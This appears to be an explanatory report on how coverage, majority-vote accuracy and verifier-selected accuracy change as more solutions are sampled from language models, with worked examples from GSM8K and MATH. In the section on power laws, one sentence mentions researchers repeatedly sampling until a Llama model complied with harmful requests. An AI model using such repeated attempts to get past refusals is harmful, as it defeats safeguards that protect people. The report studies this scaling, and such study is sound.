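# How the Accuracy of Verifier-Chosen Answers Changes with the Number of Sampled Solutions

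## Sampling many solutions and choosing one answer

A large language model often gives different answers when asked the same question many times. Repeated sampling uses this variation by having the model write many candidate solutions to a question, then having a second procedure pick the answer returned to the user. Researchers consider this a form of "test-time scaling" because the extra computation happens after training, when the model is in use. The technique can fail because the model never writes a correct solution, or because it writes one and the procedure does not pick it.

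The generator is the language model that writes the solutions. The verifier judges those solutions without access to the correct answer. It may be a model trained to score solutions, a general-purpose language model told to check them, or a program such as a test suite. The sample count, N, is the number of solutions the generator writes for one question.

### Why repeated samples differ

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding procedure converts the scores into probabilities and selects one token, which joins the text before the next step begins. The conversion depends on a setting, the temperature T: a token with raw score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). A low temperature exaggerates the differences between scores and a high one flattens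 them. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this out for a toy vocabulary of four tokens:

| Raw score of the token | Chance at T = 0.5 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 87% | 64% | 45% |
| 1.35 | 9% | 20% | 25% |
| 1.0 | 4% | 14% | 21% |
| −1.0 | under 1% | 2% | 8% |

At temperature 1 the decoder picks a token other than the top-scoring one in more than a third of draws, and at 0.5 in about one draw in eight. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually takes the top-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding.

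A single different token can greatly change the rest of a solution, because the probability of each later token depends on the text so far. For example, if one solution to a word problem starts by multiplying kilograms by the number of dogs and another starts by multiplying kilograms by the number of days, they may well reach different totals.

Even greedy decoding can produce different outputs from the same prompt. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 distinct texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The texts differed because the serving software adds numbers in an order that depends on how many requests it processes together, and the order affects rounding. Repeated sampling does not rely on this effect. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) used a positive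 temperature as their only source of variety. Every attempt used the same prompt and settings, and none had access to the others.

Sampling at a higher temperature makes solutions more varied but lowers the accuracy of each one. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, tested a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems and measured 42.3% accuracy with greedy decoding and 21.4% at temperature 1. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tried several settings and chose temperature 0 for one guess and 0.7 for a hundred. Single-sample accuracy, p, is the probability that one sampled solution to a given question is correct. It therefore depends on the generator, its settings and the question.

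### Two sets of problems with known answers

Measuring accuracy requires questions with known answers. Much of the evidence comes from two 2021 collections of mathematics problems.

Cobbe and colleagues released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems written by people, with roughly 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. These figures are rounded, and *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,319 test problems. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. A bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve all of them, but a small group of nine- to twelve-year-olds scored 60% when OpenAI gave them a sample of the test.

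One of the problems concerns a kennel with three German Shepherds and two Bulldogs. Each German Shepherd eats 5 kilograms of food a day and each Bulldog eats 3. How much food do the dogs need in a week? The reference solution goes:

- German Shepherds: 3 × 5 = 15 kilograms a day
- Bulldogs: 2 × 3 = 6 kilograms a day
- Together: 15 + 6 = 21 kilograms a day
- In a week: 21 × 7 = 147 kilograms

Cobbe and colleagues show two failed attempts at the problem. The smaller of their two models multiplied 5 by 7 and 2 by 7, then added the results to get 49. The larger one multiplied 5 by 7 and 3 by 7 and got 56, which would feed one dog of each breed. The arithmetic in both attempts is correct, but both multiply the wrong quantities, so checking the arithmetic alone would miss the mistake.

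Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021) introduced a harder dataset, MATH, in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing, and covers seven subjects from prealgebra to precalculus at five levels of difficulty. In one easy example, Tom picks two marbles from a red, a green, a blue and three identical yellow ones, and the task is to count the different pairs he could pick. The answer is 7, because he could pick one pair of yellows or six pairs of different colours. On a sample of 20 problems, with an hour and no calculator, a student who disliked mathematics got 8 right and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 18. Language models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9% on the benchmark.

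Both collections are still useful for studying selection, though they no longer test the strongest models. Their answers are short and easy to check, and a small generator still gets many of the questions wrong, which leaves room for selection to improve accuracy.

A program called the grader extracts the final answer from each solution and compares it with the reference answer. For GSM8K, where answers are numbers, *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extracts them by pattern matching. Hou's grader takes the answer from a marked box or the last line, then tests whether it is mathematically equal to the reference answer. MATH needs more rules because one answer can take many forms. Hendrycks and colleagues have models put the final answer in a box. Their grader ignores spaces, accepts answers with or without units, and treats 0.5 and 1/2 as the same. Zhou and colleagues added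 a language model as a second grader to catch correct answers that their software had marked wrong.

In all these experiments, a solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the reference answer, even if its reasoning is wrong. This seems to be a fairly small problem on GSM8K, where Brown and colleagues read 105 solutions with matching answers and judged the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. A few reference answers are also wrong.

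### From many solutions to one answer

The verifier does not see the reference answer. This makes the experiments resemble real use, where the person asking does not have the answer either. In Zhou and colleagues' definition, a verifier takes a problem and one candidate solution and either accepts or rejects the solution. Many verifiers output a number instead. The one that Cobbe and colleagues trained on labelled solutions outputs the probability that a solution is correct, which can be converted to a verdict by accepting solutions that score above a threshold. A generative verifier is a language model that writes out its checking in prose before giving a verdict.

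The literature commonly describes three ways of choosing an answer. Majority vote returns the final answer that occurs most often among the samples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it under the name self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It needs no verifier, only a way to tell when two final answers are the same. Best-of-N returns the sample that the verifier scores highest. Rejection sampling draws solutions until the verifier accepts one, and returns it. *ROC-n-reroll*, a theoretical study of imperfect verifiers, treats best-of-N and rejection sampling as the main methods that depend on a verifier.

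### Three meanings of "verification accuracy"

"Verification accuracy" can refer to any of three quantities, and one can be high while another is low.

Judgment accuracy is how often the verifier is right about a single solution, regardless of how the verdict is used. Its two components are the true positive rate, which is the probability that the verifier accepts a correct solution, and the false positive rate, which is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The share of right verdicts depends on the mix of correct and wrong solutions, so Zhou and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive rate and the rate at which the verifier rejects wrong solutions.

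Selected-answer accuracy is the share of questions for which the final selected answer is correct. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) reports it for best-of-N, separately from its measures of single scores.

Coverage, or pass@N, is the share of questions for which at least one of the N samples is correct. Cobbe and colleagues call it test@N. It is measured without a verifier, and it equals the accuracy of a perfect verifier, which would choose a correct solution whenever the samples included one.

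Suppose the generator writes ten solutions to the kennel problem, two correct and eight wrong, and a verifier scores them as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Final answer | Samples | Verifier's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 147 (correct) | 2 | 0.90, 0.80 |
| 49 | 4 | 0.40, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 |
| 56 | 3 | 0.95, 0.30, 0.25 |
| 21 | 1 | 0.05 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the verifier accepts both correct solutions and rejects seven of the eight wrong ones. It therefore judges nine of the ten solutions correctly, and its balanced accuracy is about 94%. Best-of-N still returns 56, because the one wrong solution that the verifier accepts has the highest score. Majority vote returns 49. Rejection sampling returns the first accepted solution it reaches, so if the order is random, it returns 147 with probability 2/3. The question counts as solved when measuring coverage, because at least one sampled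 solution is correct.

Best-of-N depends only on which solution scores highest, so it can also succeed when the verifier classifies individual solutions poorly. A verifier that scored all ten solutions above 0.5 would be wrong about eight of them, but best-of-N would still return 147 if the two correct solutions had the highest scores. A verifier that rejected all ten would be right about eight of them but would leave no answer to return.

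Hou's experiment shows the same pattern at a larger scale. Hou used 512 GSM8K questions with 32 samples each and built verifiers of known quality by flipping a fixed share of the true grader's verdicts. Coverage was 77%, and the unflipped grader, a perfect verifier, selected a correct answer for the same share of questions. With 10% of verdicts flipped, judgment accuracy is 90% by construction, but selected-answer accuracy fell to 53%. This happens because wrong solutions can outnumber correct ones among those the verifier accepts. On a hard question with 2 correct samples out of 32, for example, it accepts on average 1.8 correct solutions and 3 wrong ones, so a choice among them is more likely to be wrong than right.

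The selection gap is coverage minus the accuracy of the selected answer at the same N. In Hou's experiment with the 10% verifier, it is 24 percentage points. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes the gap under majority vote as the solvable problems for which the vote does not return the correct answer. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) expresses the same relation as a product, in which the chance of success equals the chance that a correct candidate exists times the chance that the procedure selects it if it exists. Coverage is the first factor, and the gap comes entirely from the second.

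Some published figures need care here. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports a "selection accuracy" that counts only mixed questions, those with at least one correct and one incorrect sample. That isolates the verifier's contribution, since no choice can go wrong when every sample is correct or go right when none is. But it is a different number from selected-answer accuracy. Let A be the share of questions on which all N samples are correct, M the share of mixed questions, and s the selection accuracy on the mixed ones. As long as the procedure always returns one of the samples:

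- coverage = A + M
- selected-answer accuracy = A + M × s
- selection gap = M × (1 − s)

If A is 60%, M is 30% and s is 80%, coverage is 90%, selected-answer accuracy is 84% and the gap is 6 points. Because s and selected-answer accuracy are different measures, one paper's 80% for s should not be compared with another's 84% for selected-answer accuracy. Zhou and colleagues use a third measure, the average accuracy of all the solutions the verifier accepts, which equals the expected accuracy of picking one of them at random.

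This report examines how these quantities change as N grows from one into the hundreds or thousands. Each additional sample requires another full solution from the generator and, where there is a verifier, usually another check. It also adds a chance of getting a correct solution or a wrong one that gets a high score.

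## The chance that at least one sample is correct

Coverage follows from the sample count N and from one number per question, the single-sample accuracy p.

### One question

A single attempt at a question fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance that at least one succeeds is what remains:

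coverage of one question = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each sample is independently correct with probability p = 0.1, the chance that at least one is correct is 65% with ten samples and 90% with 22. With p = 0.001, reaching 90% takes 2,302 samples. When p is small, reaching 90% takes roughly 2.3/p samples, so dividing p by ten multiplies the number of samples by about ten.

Independence is a reasonable assumption because no attempt has access to the others. It could still fail if the generator had good and bad sessions, with a different p in each. *When More Sampling Hurts* tests this on samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that made 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems in each of five sessions. A problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions beyond ordinary sampling noise. The correlation between attempts due to sharing a session was about 0.0007, where 1 would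 mean that every session was all correct or all wrong.

### Many questions

Coverage on a benchmark is the average of this formula over the questions. The table uses three questions with p = 0.9, 0.1 and 0.001. Its last column shows the result of applying the formula to their average p instead.

| Samples per question | p = 0.9 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.001 | True coverage | Formula applied to the average p |
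|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 0.1% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 100% | 65% | 1% | 55% | 98% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% | 100% |

The shortcut of using the average p fails because extra accuracy on an easy question cannot make up for lost accuracy on a hard one. Suppose two questions both have p = 1/3, so the chance that ten samples all miss is 1.7% for each. Now let p fall to 0 on the first question and rise to 2/3 on the second. The average p is still 1/3, but the chance of a miss rises to 100% on the first question and can fall by at most 1.7 percentage points on the second, so the average chance of a miss rises to about 50%.

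(1 − p)^N is a convex function of p, meaning that its graph curves upward. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function evaluated at the average. The true miss rate is therefore at least as high as the one calculated from the average p. For two or more samples, the two rates are equal only if every question has the same p.

The error is large on real benchmarks too. Iyengar gives the example of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 128 MATH problems, which it solves 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, coverage at ten samples would be 1 − 0.73^10, or 96%. Using each problem's measured solve rate instead gives 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, so even perfect success on the other 84 would bring coverage to only about 66%.

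### Ten thousand samples per problem

Iyengar's figures come from samples that Brown and colleagues released in 2024. They picked 128 test problems at random from GSM8K and another 128 from MATH, then drew 10,000 solutions to each problem from each of two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. They put five worked examples in each prompt, sampled at a temperature of 0.6, and limited solutions to 512 tokens. They also used the same samples to estimate coverage at every smaller N, with a formula that averages over all subsets of that size.

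| Benchmark | Generator | Accuracy at one sample | Coverage at 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77% | 100% |
| GSM8K | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 93% | 99% |
| MATH | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 27% | 98% |
| MATH | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 48% | 98% |

*When More Sampling Hurts* recomputed these figures from the released samples, with one exception. It lists the larger model's coverage on GSM8K as 1.00, but Brown and colleagues report one problem that the model never matched in 10,000 attempts, so its coverage is 127 of 128. The answer key for that problem is wrong. A man at the races loses $5, wins $11 and then loses one and a half times his winnings, and the problem asks for his average loss. He loses $16.50 on the third race, so his average loss is $3.50 per race. The reference solution uses $15 for the third race and gets $3. The smaller model also got $3 in some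 samples, so its 100% coverage counts a wrong answer that happened to match the key.

On MATH, the smaller model's coverage was 82.9% at 100 samples and 98.44% at 10,000, so a hundredfold increase in sampling raised it by about 16 points. Much weaker generators gained more. Pythia-160M went from 0.27% at one sample to 57% at 10,000. But on a set of programming-contest problems, all eight Pythia models still had zero coverage after 10,000 attempts per problem.

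Brown and colleagues described the curves with a simple formula, which they call an exponentiated power law. In their notation c is coverage and k is the sample count:

c = exp(a k^b)

The constants a and b are both negative for a curve that rises towards 100%. At k = 1 the formula reduces to exp(a), so a sets the accuracy at one sample, and b sets how fast the curve climbs. The fit used 40 points spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. It was close for most models and tasks and worst for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of competition problems for which the model must write a proof that a computer can check. With negative constants the formula always approaches 100% as k grows, so it eventually overestimates accuracy on any benchmark containing questions that the generator will never solve.

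### Why the benchmark follows a power law

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) addresses a puzzle left by these results. On a single question, each new sample multiplies the chance that all samples so far are wrong by 1 − p, so this miss rate decays exponentially. That is much faster than a power law, in which the miss rate shrinks in proportion to N^(−α) for some constant α. When the researchers tested the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems, the miss rate decayed exponentially on every problem, but the average across problems followed a power law.

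The miss rate can fall as a power law because questions vary in difficulty. Let p be the chance that a single sample solves a given question. After N samples, the generator has almost certainly solved the questions with p far above 1/N and almost certainly missed those with p far below it, so the benchmark's miss rate is roughly the share of questions with p below 1/N. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 mostly solves questions with p between 1% and 0.1%, and going to 10,000 mostly solves those between 0.1% and 0.01%. If each of these bands holds a fixed fraction of the questions still unsolved, the miss rate falls by the same factor with every tenfold increase in N, which is a power law.

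We can make this exact by assuming that p, the chance that one sample answers a given question correctly, follows a Beta distribution across questions. This distribution covers the interval from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, α and β, with a density proportional to p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1). When α is small, many questions have p close to 0.

1. The benchmark's miss rate is the average of (1 − p)^N over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from β − 1 to β + N − 1. The integral is therefore another Beta function, and the miss rate equals B(α, β + N) / B(α, β).
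2. Writing each Beta function in terms of the gamma function Γ, which extends the factorial to non-integers, turns the miss rate into [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].
3. The first bracket does not depend on N. For large N, the second is close to N^(−α).

So the miss rate falls as N^(−α). In the simplest case, α = β = 1, all values of p are equally common and the miss rate is exactly 1/(N + 1). With ten samples, 9% of the questions then have no correct sample, although a question with the average p of 0.5 would have none only 0.1% of the time.

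Under the power law, the exponent α determines how many more samples are needed to halve the miss rate. The number of samples must be multiplied by 2^(1/α), which is 2 if α is 1, 4 if α is 0.5, and 16 if α is 0.25. On a single question with p = 0.1, by contrast, about seven more samples halve the miss rate, however many have already been drawn.

Schaeffer and colleagues proved a more general result that depends only on the density of p near zero and does not require a Beta distribution. If that density behaves like p^(b−1), the negative logarithm of coverage, which is almost equal to the miss rate once coverage is high, falls as N^(−b). Under mild conditions, a power law in coverage also implies a density of this form. Earlier researchers had repeatedly tried to get models to comply with harmful requests, and the success rate against one Llama model rose faster than any power law. The result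 explains this exception, because every request to that model worked within the number of attempts allowed, so none had a tiny chance of success.

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2024) had already derived a power law from a simple statistical model of memorization. The difficulty explanation has the advantage that one can check it against the measured values of p.

The MATH results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct allow a rough check. For these results, *When More Sampling Hurts* gives a mean of 0.27 for p and an intraclass correlation, which measures the spread of p, of 0.48. The Beta distribution with that mean and spread has α ≈ 0.29 and β ≈ 0.79. The table compares this distribution's predictions with those of c = exp(a k^b), where a ≈ −1.31 and b ≈ −0.42 are chosen to match the measured values at 1 and 100 samples.

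| Samples | All problems equally hard | Beta distribution | exp(a k^b) | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| 10 | 96% | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| 100 | 100% | 79% | 83% | 83% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 94% | 97% | 98% |

Both curves fit far better than the assumption of equal difficulty, but both are too low at the largest N. The Beta distribution predicts that about seven of the 128 problems would remain unsolved after 10,000 samples, but only two did. Some error of this kind is likely with a finite benchmark, because a smooth distribution always includes questions with a still smaller p, while 128 real problems include a hardest one. Once N is large enough that only the hardest solvable problems matter, the curve follows the exponential decay in the chance that they remain unsolved.

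Predicting coverage at 10,000 samples from a much smaller experiment is harder, because most of the informative questions will have no correct samples yet. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, compared several methods on MATH, programming problems and harmful requests. One common approach plots the logarithm of coverage against the logarithm of N and extends a straight line. Its errors were large, and it sometimes predicted coverage above 100%. The points on such a line are not independent, since they all come from the same samples, and the early part of a curve may have a different slope from the later part. (This is a cruder formula than exp(a k^b), which cannot exceed 100% when its constants are negative.)

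Their own method counts the correct samples on each question, finds the α and β that make those counts most probable, and calculates coverage at any N from the resulting distribution. It therefore treats a question with no correct samples as having a low but unknown p, rather than p = 0. They also drew more of the samples from the questions with the fewest successes, because at large N coverage is nearly the same whether an easy question has p = 0.25 or 0.75. With 10,000 samples in total, their predictions were closer than those of the other methods to curves measured with 10,000 samples per question.

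It is impossible to determine from samples alone whether p is zero or just very small. If p were 0.0003, a generator would still have a 5% chance of failing 10,000 times in a row. The distinction matters for extrapolation because questions with p = 0 keep coverage below 100% no matter how many samples are drawn.

### Are rare correct answers lucky guesses?

Pythia-160M is such a weak model that its 57% on competition mathematics may come from guessing. Many MATH answers are small whole numbers. A program that picked whole numbers from 1 to 100 at random would match any given answer in that range with probability 0.01 per guess, so its coverage of those problems would be 63% after 100 guesses and nearly 100% after 1,000. According to *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), guessing can inflate coverage at large N because one match earns full credit and mathematics benchmarks usually ignore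 the reasoning.

The most direct evidence comes from Brown and colleagues, who read 105 matching GSM8K solutions by hand, all from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They graded three solutions per problem and grouped the problems by single-sample accuracy.

| Single-sample accuracy | Problems in the group | Solutions graded | Valid reasoning | Invalid reasoning | Wrong reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
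| 0–10% | 5 | 15 | 11 | 1 | 3 |
| 10–25% | 10 | 30 | 27 | 3 | 0 |
| 25–75% | 29 | 30 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| 75–100% | 84 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

Overall, 91% of the solutions are valid, but the objection concerns the first row, which has few solutions. Without the horse-racing problem, 11 of 12 solutions in that row were valid, and those 12 came from only four problems. Even if the 12 were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the valid share would run from about 62% to almost 100%. That is enough to reject the idea that most rare correct answers on GSM8K are guesses, but a quarter of them could still be guesses.

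The coverage curve would change little if a quarter of the matching solutions were invalid. If each attempt at a question has probability p of producing a matching solution, and a fraction v of those solutions are valid, the chance of a valid solution on each attempt is vp. For small p, counting only valid solutions among N samples gives about the same coverage as counting all matches among vN samples. With v = 0.75, for example, 1,000 samples give about the coverage that 750 would give if every match were valid. Guessing distorts coverage badly only on questions where nearly all the matches are guesses.

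The hand grading covered only GSM8K, so it cannot rule out such questions on MATH. Its hardest group also includes problems with p as high as 10%, while the gains between 100 and 10,000 samples come mainly from problems with p below 1%. Guessing could still explain part of Pythia-160M's 57% on MATH.

Later researchers have tried using language models to grade reasoning on a larger scale. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) introduces CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the written reasoning. It is the same as ordinary coverage, except that a sample counts only if both its final answer and its reasoning are correct. The difference between the two measures should show how much of ordinary coverage comes from guesses.

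What CoT-Pass@k measures depends on whether the judge evaluates the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) audits the measure with the original judge prompt and three judgments per solution. It tests whether the verdict depends on the reasoning or the final answer by damaging each separately. With two of the judge models, approval collapsed when the final answer was wrong. The average difference between ordinary coverage and CoT-Pass@k also shrank from 19.7 points to 4.1 from one generation of solution-generating models to the next. Better reasoning could explain this, but so could a judge that mainly follows the final answer, since it would approve nearly everything once most answers are right. The small difference is therefore weak evidence that guessing has become rare, and the hand-graded solutions remain more informative even though there are few of them.

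### How training changes coverage

Training can raise single-sample accuracy while lowering coverage at many samples. Suppose a generator has p = 0.5 on one question and 0.02 on another, and training changes these to 0.9 and 0.001. The average accuracy rises from 26% to 45%, but coverage at 100 samples falls from 93% to 55%. The first question was already almost certain to get a correct answer within 100 samples, so its improvement adds almost nothing to coverage.

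Cobbe and colleagues saw this effect in 2021 when they trained a six-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K training problems for 100 epochs, or passes through the whole set. Accuracy with a single guess improved for almost the whole run, but coverage at 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then dropped sharply. They attributed the drop to the model becoming overconfident after seeing the same solutions repeatedly, which made its samples less varied. They therefore stopped after two epochs when training the generator that supplied solutions for their verifier.

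Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is now a standard way to train models for mathematics. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) applied GRPO, a common version of this method, to Qwen2.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. Zhou tested on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, with 256 samples per problem. The figures for the trained model are averages over three training runs.

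| Samples | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.2% | 25.1% |
| 4 | 22.4% | 36.8% |
| 16 | 39.2% | 49.6% |
| 64 | 57.8% | 60.8% |
| 256 | 69.1% | 68.3% |

The trained model's lead of 15 points at one sample becomes a deficit of 0.8 points at 256. This deficit is about the size of the standard deviation between runs (0.7), although all three runs ended below the original model. On 500 MATH problems there was no reversal. Training raised accuracy at one sample from 34.5% to 74.1% and coverage at 256 from 96.2% to 97.2%. On both benchmarks, the large gain at one sample mostly disappears at 256. Zhou cites a 2025 finding by Yue and colleagues that trained models had lower coverage at large N across several training algorithms and model families.

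Zhou's explanation starts from the same formula as coverage. GRPO compares solutions within a small group, here eight per problem, and rewards those that score above the group's average. On a problem with p = 0.01, all eight solutions fail 92% of the time, which leaves nothing to compare, so the problem contributes little or no learning signal. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems make the model more likely to use its most common approaches across problems, so the rare correct approach can become even rarer before training reinforces it.

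If this is right, the losses should be concentrated in problems that the original model can solve but rarely does. Zhou tested this on a separate set of 3,000 problems. On those with p between roughly 0.2% and 10%, coverage at 256 samples fell by 39 points. Coverage in this group fell in every run, but the exact size of the loss is uncertain. One table lists an average of 654 lost problems in this group and another lists only 201 among all problems, so the two cannot describe the same set.

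The loss is also avoidable. On problems where eight samples from the original model had all failed, Zhou trained the new model to stay close to the original's behaviour instead of learning from rewards. This gave 29.0% at one sample and 73.0% at 256 on Omni-MATH, both higher than with ordinary GRPO. Stopping early also helped. In a single run, the model's accuracy at one sample was 25.0% after 300 of the 1,000 training updates, as high as at the end, and its coverage at 256 samples was 70.2%, compared with 68.4% after all 1,000.

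## Majority voting as samples increase

Majority voting needs no verifier, so it gives a baseline that any verifier should beat. Wang and colleagues proposed it because they hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning agree on a final answer more often than mistaken ones do. In one of their examples, Henry stops twice on a 60-mile bike trip, first after 20 miles and then 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he rode between the stops. With greedy decoding, Google's PaLM-540B subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled solutions reached the correct answer of 25 in different ways, one by computing 60 − 20 − 15 and the other 45 − 20.

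Voting over 40 samples raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K to 74.4%, from 56.5% with greedy decoding. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the solution, adjusted for length, and got almost the same result (74.1%). They suggested starting with five or ten samples, because accuracy usually levelled off quickly.

### Why the vote settles on one answer

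Suppose the generator gives each possible final answer to a question with some fixed probability, and one answer, a*, is more likely than any other. Let the margin γ be the probability of a* minus the probability of the runner-up. As N grows, the vote becomes almost certain to return a*:

1. Pick any rival answer and keep a score. Add 1 for every sample that gives a*, subtract 1 for every sample that gives the rival, and ignore the rest. The rival can win only if the final score is zero or below.
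2. On average, the score rises by at least γ per sample. By the law of large numbers, the average change per sample approaches its expected value, which is positive, so the chance of a final score of zero or below shrinks to nothing. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent quantities, puts that chance at no more than exp(−Nγ²/2).
3. With m possible answers there are m − 1 rivals, so the chance that any of them catches a* is at most (m − 1) exp(−Nγ²/2). This also goes to zero as N grows.
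4. If a* is correct, accuracy on the question therefore approaches 100%. If a* is wrong, it approaches 0%.

As the number of samples grows, majority-vote accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of questions whose most common answer is correct. Chen, Davis and colleagues proved the convergence for a single question in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?* (2024). *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) has similar theorems, including one for votes weighted by a verifier's scores. The explicit bound in step 3 comes from *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026). The proof assumes a single most common answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) shows that if a correct and a wrong answer are tied for most common, each wins the vote half the time in the limit.

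### Two questions with the same single-sample accuracy

The limit depends on both p and how the errors are distributed. The table compares two invented questions, both with p = 0.3. The first has concentrated errors, with one wrong answer at 40% and three others at 10% each. The second has scattered errors, with seven wrong answers at 10% each. Ties are broken at random.

| Samples | Coverage (both questions) | Vote accuracy, concentrated errors | Vote accuracy, scattered errors |
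|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 32% | 57% |
| 100 | 100% | 11% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 100% | under 0.1% | 100% |

When errors are concentrated, drawing more samples makes it almost certain that a correct solution will appear but lose the vote. Accuracy rises slightly at ten samples because the three rare errors seldom win by then, while the 40% answer does not yet consistently beat the correct one.

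Majority voting requires only a plurality, meaning more votes than any other answer. If the wrong samples are spread across many different answers, the correct answer can win with only 30% of the samples. An answer with more than half the probability always wins in the limit of many samples, but it needs more than half only when there are two possible answers.

The margin, which is 0.1 with concentrated errors and 0.2 with scattered ones, largely determines how quickly the vote settles. Since the bound depends on the square of the margin, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of samples required. The bound also overestimates this number. With concentrated errors, it requires about 880 samples to guarantee that the 40% answer wins at least 95% of the time, but about 190 are enough.

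### Vote accuracy on released samples

In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick measured vote accuracy on solutions that other researchers had released. For GSM8K, they used Brown and colleagues' 10,000 solutions per problem. For MATH, they used the same 256-sample sessions from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that they had tested for independence.

| Benchmark | Generator | Samples per problem | Accuracy at one sample | Vote accuracy | Coverage |
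|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 128 problems | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10,000 | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| GSM8K, 128 problems | Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 10,000 | 93% | 97% | 99% |
| MATH, 500 problems | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 256 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

On GSM8K, the 8B model produced a matching answer to each of the 128 problems, but the majority vote was wrong on about 17 of them. On MATH, the 1B model's majority-vote accuracy barely changed after about 64 samples, and the selection gap reached 43 percentage points.

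On the MATH samples, majority voting chose the correct answer for 45% of the problems, but the correct answer made up more than half the samples for only 20%. So more than half of the vote's successes came from problems where the model was wrong at least half the time, but its wrong answers were scattered enough that the correct one was still the most common.

The theorem covers the limit, but these measurements use a finite N, at which the vote would still be unsettled on some questions where the top two answers are almost equally likely. For example, if the correct answer had a probability of 10% and its nearest rival 8%, the rival would still beat or tie it in more than a fifth of 256-sample votes. Average accuracy can look flat while accuracy on such questions is still changing, because late gains on some offset late losses on others.

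Bay and Yearick suggest estimating how many samples a vote needs from the "effective number of answers", which is 1 divided by the sum of the squared answer probabilities. If k answers are equally likely, it equals k. The median on the MATH problems was about 13, so the 256 samples were far from 256 different answers. (Their "effective number of samples" is a different quantity that concerns the precision of a benchmark score.) The effective number of answers is only a rough guide to when the vote settles. In the invented examples, the question with scattered errors has more effective answers than the one with concentrated errors (6.3 versus 3.6), but its vote settles sooner because its margin is larger.

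Bay and Yearick could not calculate vote accuracy for the larger Llama models on MATH because their program could extract only numeric answers. Brown and colleagues had already compared majority voting on MATH with two methods that use a reward model. As the number of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct increased from 100 to 10,000, the largest improvement among the three methods was from 40.50% to 41.41%, or about one problem in 128, while coverage rose by about 16 points.

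Newer models have a smaller gap between vote accuracy and coverage, at least with few samples. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 questions from mathematics contests held in 2025 and 2026. With 16 samples, vote accuracy averaged 78.4% and coverage 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the samples 43% of the time (95% confidence interval: 32% to 56%).

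### Accuracy that rises and then falls

Majority-vote accuracy on a benchmark can rise and then fall as the number of votes increases. Chen and colleagues observed this with GPT-3.5 on high-school physics questions and on AVERITEC, where the model had to assign one of four verdicts to each of 500 factual claims. On AVERITEC, they varied the number of votes from 2 to 1,000.

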